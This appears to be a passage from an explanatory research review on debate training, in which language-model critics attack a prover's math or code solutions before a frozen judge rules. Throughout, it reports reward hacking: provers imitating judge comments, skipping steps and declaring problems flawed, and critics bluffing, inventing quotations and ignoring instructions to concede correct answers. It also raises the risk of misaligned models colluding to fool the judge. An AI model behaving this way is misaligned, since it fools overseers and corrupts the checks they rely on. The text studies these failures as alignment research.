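The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge solved 93% of problems and the handicapped prover about 20%, so the judge's own answers were almost an answer key. A judge that could solve only 60% of the problems would reject the right answer to the other 40%. In the programming test, where the judge chose among 16 programs, answering first reduced the gap between acceptance and accuracy from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also needs answers that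 a program can compare, which rules out most essays and research plans.

### A fixed panel is still a fixed verifier

A panel of frozen judges combines their verdicts by a fixed rule, so the prover can train against the panel exactly as it would against a single judge. Adding a judge helps only if it rejects wrong answers that the others accept. A calculator, or a judge that works out its own answer first, is more likely to do that than another model that rates how convincing an answer looks.

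A prover that trains against a unanimous panel acts like a league exploiter in AlphaStar, because it searches for answers that every judge accepts. AlphaStar's main agents then trained against what the exploiters had found, but frozen judges are not updated in response to what the prover finds. To make a panel work like a league, developers would have to use trusted labels to identify the wrong answers that the panel accepted, and then add or retrain a judge to catch them.

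## Can a critic protect a judge that stays frozen?

A critic can protect a frozen judge, at least on contest-style math problems, but only if developers also stop the critic from exploiting the judge. In debate training, a prover solves a problem, a critic attacks the solution, and the judge decides after reading both. The critic learns to look for the mistakes the prover is currently making, so the evidence the judge reads changes during training even though its weights don't.

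In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such training for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In their version, two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent was more truthful and useful. Later experiments used a language model as the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of which were wrong. In the newer experiments, the prover chooses its own answer, so training can change how often it is right.

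Suppose a judge that reads solutions alone gives a right one a score of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.95. Training would favor the wrong one. Now a critic attacks both. It finds a real error in the wrong solution, whose score drops to 0.30, while the best objection to the right solution lowers its score only to 0.70. The prover then earns more by being right. In the ideal version of this game, the prover looks for the answer a that maximizes

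min over critiques c of J(a, c)

where J is the judge's score. This favors right answers only if real errors make for more persuasive critiques than invented ones. If the critic finds a phrase that lowers every score to 0.05, the prover learns nothing.

The judge and the critic together give the prover a verifier that keeps changing, but the critic itself still faces a fixed judge with all its original weaknesses.

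### One model in both roles

Kenton and colleagues trained a prover of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on a private set of problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The prover started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

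The same model played prover and critic, with different prompts:

1. The prover reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in an answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If r is the share of votes for the prover, the prover earns r and the critic earns 1 − r.

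If six of the eight votes favor the prover, the prover earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random and samples several versions of it. When it picks the critic's turn, for example, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it, so the critiques can be compared fairly.

The critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, so it has no incentive to admit that a solution is right. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, as long as the prover's solutions get better, because they keep only the prover's first answer after training.

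### What the prover learned without a critic

When the prover trained against the judge alone, its accuracy peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues found that the prover had learned to add comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The prover also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights did not change.

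These habits carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, a prover rewarded by the answer key did much worse on held-out problems. The gap between training and held-out rewards widened much less for the prover rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

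To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth scores 0. If a judge accepts 36 of 40 right answers and 12 of 60 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.69. If an exploit raises the number of accepted wrong answers to 48, the MCC falls to 0.13. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, which the false-positive rate does not measure.

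The judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. A rise in the prover's accuracy can lower the MCC by itself, but not by much. If the judge in the example kept its original error rates, its MCC would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68 as the prover's accuracy rose from 67% to 75%.

### A slightly higher peak that lasted

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
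|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic raised the peak by 2.1 percentage points, and the answer key raised it by 4.7. The ratio of these gains gives the paper's main figure, that debate recovered about 45% of the gap. This percentage is less certain than it looks because the peak for the answer key comes from a single run. If that run had peaked at 76%, the same 2.1 points would have been over 60% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

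They consider it more important that accuracy leveled off near its peak instead of declining, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the judge-only run.

Debate training was also slower. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the prover's solutions. Slower training alone could delay exploitation, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the critic.

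Two players that keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, so the researchers also matched provers and critics from slightly different points in the run. Provers improved against a given critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and critics improved against a given prover until about 25%. The researchers saw no clear cycles, but the paired checkpoints were only 5% of the run apart, so they could have missed slow ones.

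### Keeping the critic in check

In early tests without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the prover's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to believe long critiques. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented the collapse. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict it. The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, whereas the prover has to prepare for any possible attack.

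The critic pointed out steps that the prover had really skipped, but even with the limits it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to sway the judge. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against every solution led to the same behavior, so the reward influenced the critic more than the instructions did.

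A word limit may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. In a separate test, the researchers froze the prover and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. It could often recognize a mistake but not convince the judge of it, which limits how much a better critic can help.

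### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A prover trained without a critic quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the prover answer the critique helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic. Debate trains two players both with and without the rebuttal, so slower training is less likely to explain the difference between the two formats.

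The rebuttal didn't help the normal judge in early tests, probably because that judge was already holding up well. The weak judge had more to gain because it was easily swayed by its critic, which relied mainly on bluffing, such as inventing quotations from the solution. After a rebuttal, the weak judge based its decisions more on the mathematics, even though the prover had also become more aggressive.

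In another test, the researchers told the prover to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They also told the weak judge's critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, yet the prover's accuracy improved about as much as with the ordinary critic. However, telling a model to mislead is a milder test than using one that has learned to deceive during training.

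### How a misled judge can still teach

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one that had a similar result without any instruction to mislead. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as both prover and critic, with a weaker judge, on the easier MATH problem set. The prover became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

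Both can happen at once because training can raise accuracy as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones, as Rad and colleagues showed for random errors. Suppose half the prover's solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A harsh critic reduces these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge's MCC falls from 0.52 to 0.25, and it now rejects most right solutions. But it accepts right solutions three times as often as wrong ones.

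*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied a related game called prover–estimator debate. Training failed, with agents either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into strategies that conveyed no information. The game's equilibria give players good incentives, but gradient-based training didn't reliably reach those equilibria.

### When critics improve the judge's verdicts

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics without training any of the models. Their critic could agree or disagree with a solution. They compared this with consultancy, in which the prover argues for its own solution unopposed. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must work out the rule that transforms one colored grid into another.

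They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing right and wrong solutions. A judge that accepts everything scores poorly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Prover and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
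|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B / gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The range in the first row comes from using two prompts for the judge. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right solutions as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepted wrong solutions reinforce exploits.

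In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic said. Because the two conditions always occurred together, we can't tell from five pairings whether either would be enough by itself. Both groups of puzzle models were also among the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

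Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before using debate to set rewards. But conditions that hold at the start may not last. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge's assessments became shorter and more superficial during training against a prover alone.

Rebuttals made almost no difference in these tests. Where the critic helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues' weak judge did benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because the critic had learned to bluff during training, which gave the prover more false claims to correct.

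### Does the critic have to keep learning?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that using a frozen critic was no better than having no critic. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the prover. This would make sense if the prover learns to exploit the frozen judge and critic together, as it would any fixed verifier. But they report few details of these experiments.

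They also cite an experiment that points the other way. Instead of training the players, it sampled many solutions and critiques and kept the ones that scored best for each player. Adding a critic improved the accuracy of the selected solutions, but selecting stronger critiques added little. Picking from at most 20 samples is a weak substitute for training, and it can't carry a trick that works on one problem over to the next. So the prover may never have become good enough at beating an ordinary critic for a better one to matter.

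*RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) reports that critics that keep learning work better than fixed ones for writing factual text and code. But its critic names one claim that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography, and an external validator checks that claim. A critic that only has to convince a frozen judge can win with an invented error, which *RLAC*'s validator would catch.

### Why the results differ

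Kenton and colleagues say problem difficulty is a key difference between their experiment and the one on MATH. The model in the MATH experiment could already solve and check most of the problems before training, and they think this is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens (word fragments). They don't claim that easy problems caused the judge exploitation, but easy problems do leave a critic fewer real errors to report. A critic that reports only real errors can win at most 5% of its debates if 95% of solutions are right, and at most 30% if 70% are right. To win more, it has to mislead the judge.

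Model strength probably matters too, as Elasky and colleagues' comparison suggests. A strong critic finds more real errors, but it may also be better at inventing false ones. The two training experiments used different models, judges, problems and rules, so their results can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of model strength.

There is better evidence that the balance between the players matters. When Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit within their own setup, accuracy collapsed. Their finding therefore applies to debate with a restricted critic, and a different judge might need different restrictions. For example, a limit on length would do little to protect a judge that believed confident short critiques.

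### Tasks without checkable answers

Researchers haven't shown that debate training prevents exploitation on tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research, where developers would need the method most. A critic can prove a program wrong with one input on which it fails. But the flaws in a research plan may be matters of judgment, and the judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

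Measuring success would also be harder. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth. But the prover that learned to invent usage policies fooled the stronger model used as its gold check, so high scores from such a model could be misleading. Labels can be unreliable even for tasks with definite answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong, and that its researchers abandoned several datasets because of this.

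The math results also concern only final answers. A final answer may still be right even when a critic exposes a faulty step, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. This removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, that checking one disputed step should be easier than solving the whole problem. Zhou's most reliable judges worked out their own answers first, and Zhou describes debate as a separate and complementary safeguard.

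Debate also assumes that both players are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They expect debate training to discourage this if it begins with models that don't yet collude, but they didn't test whether it does.
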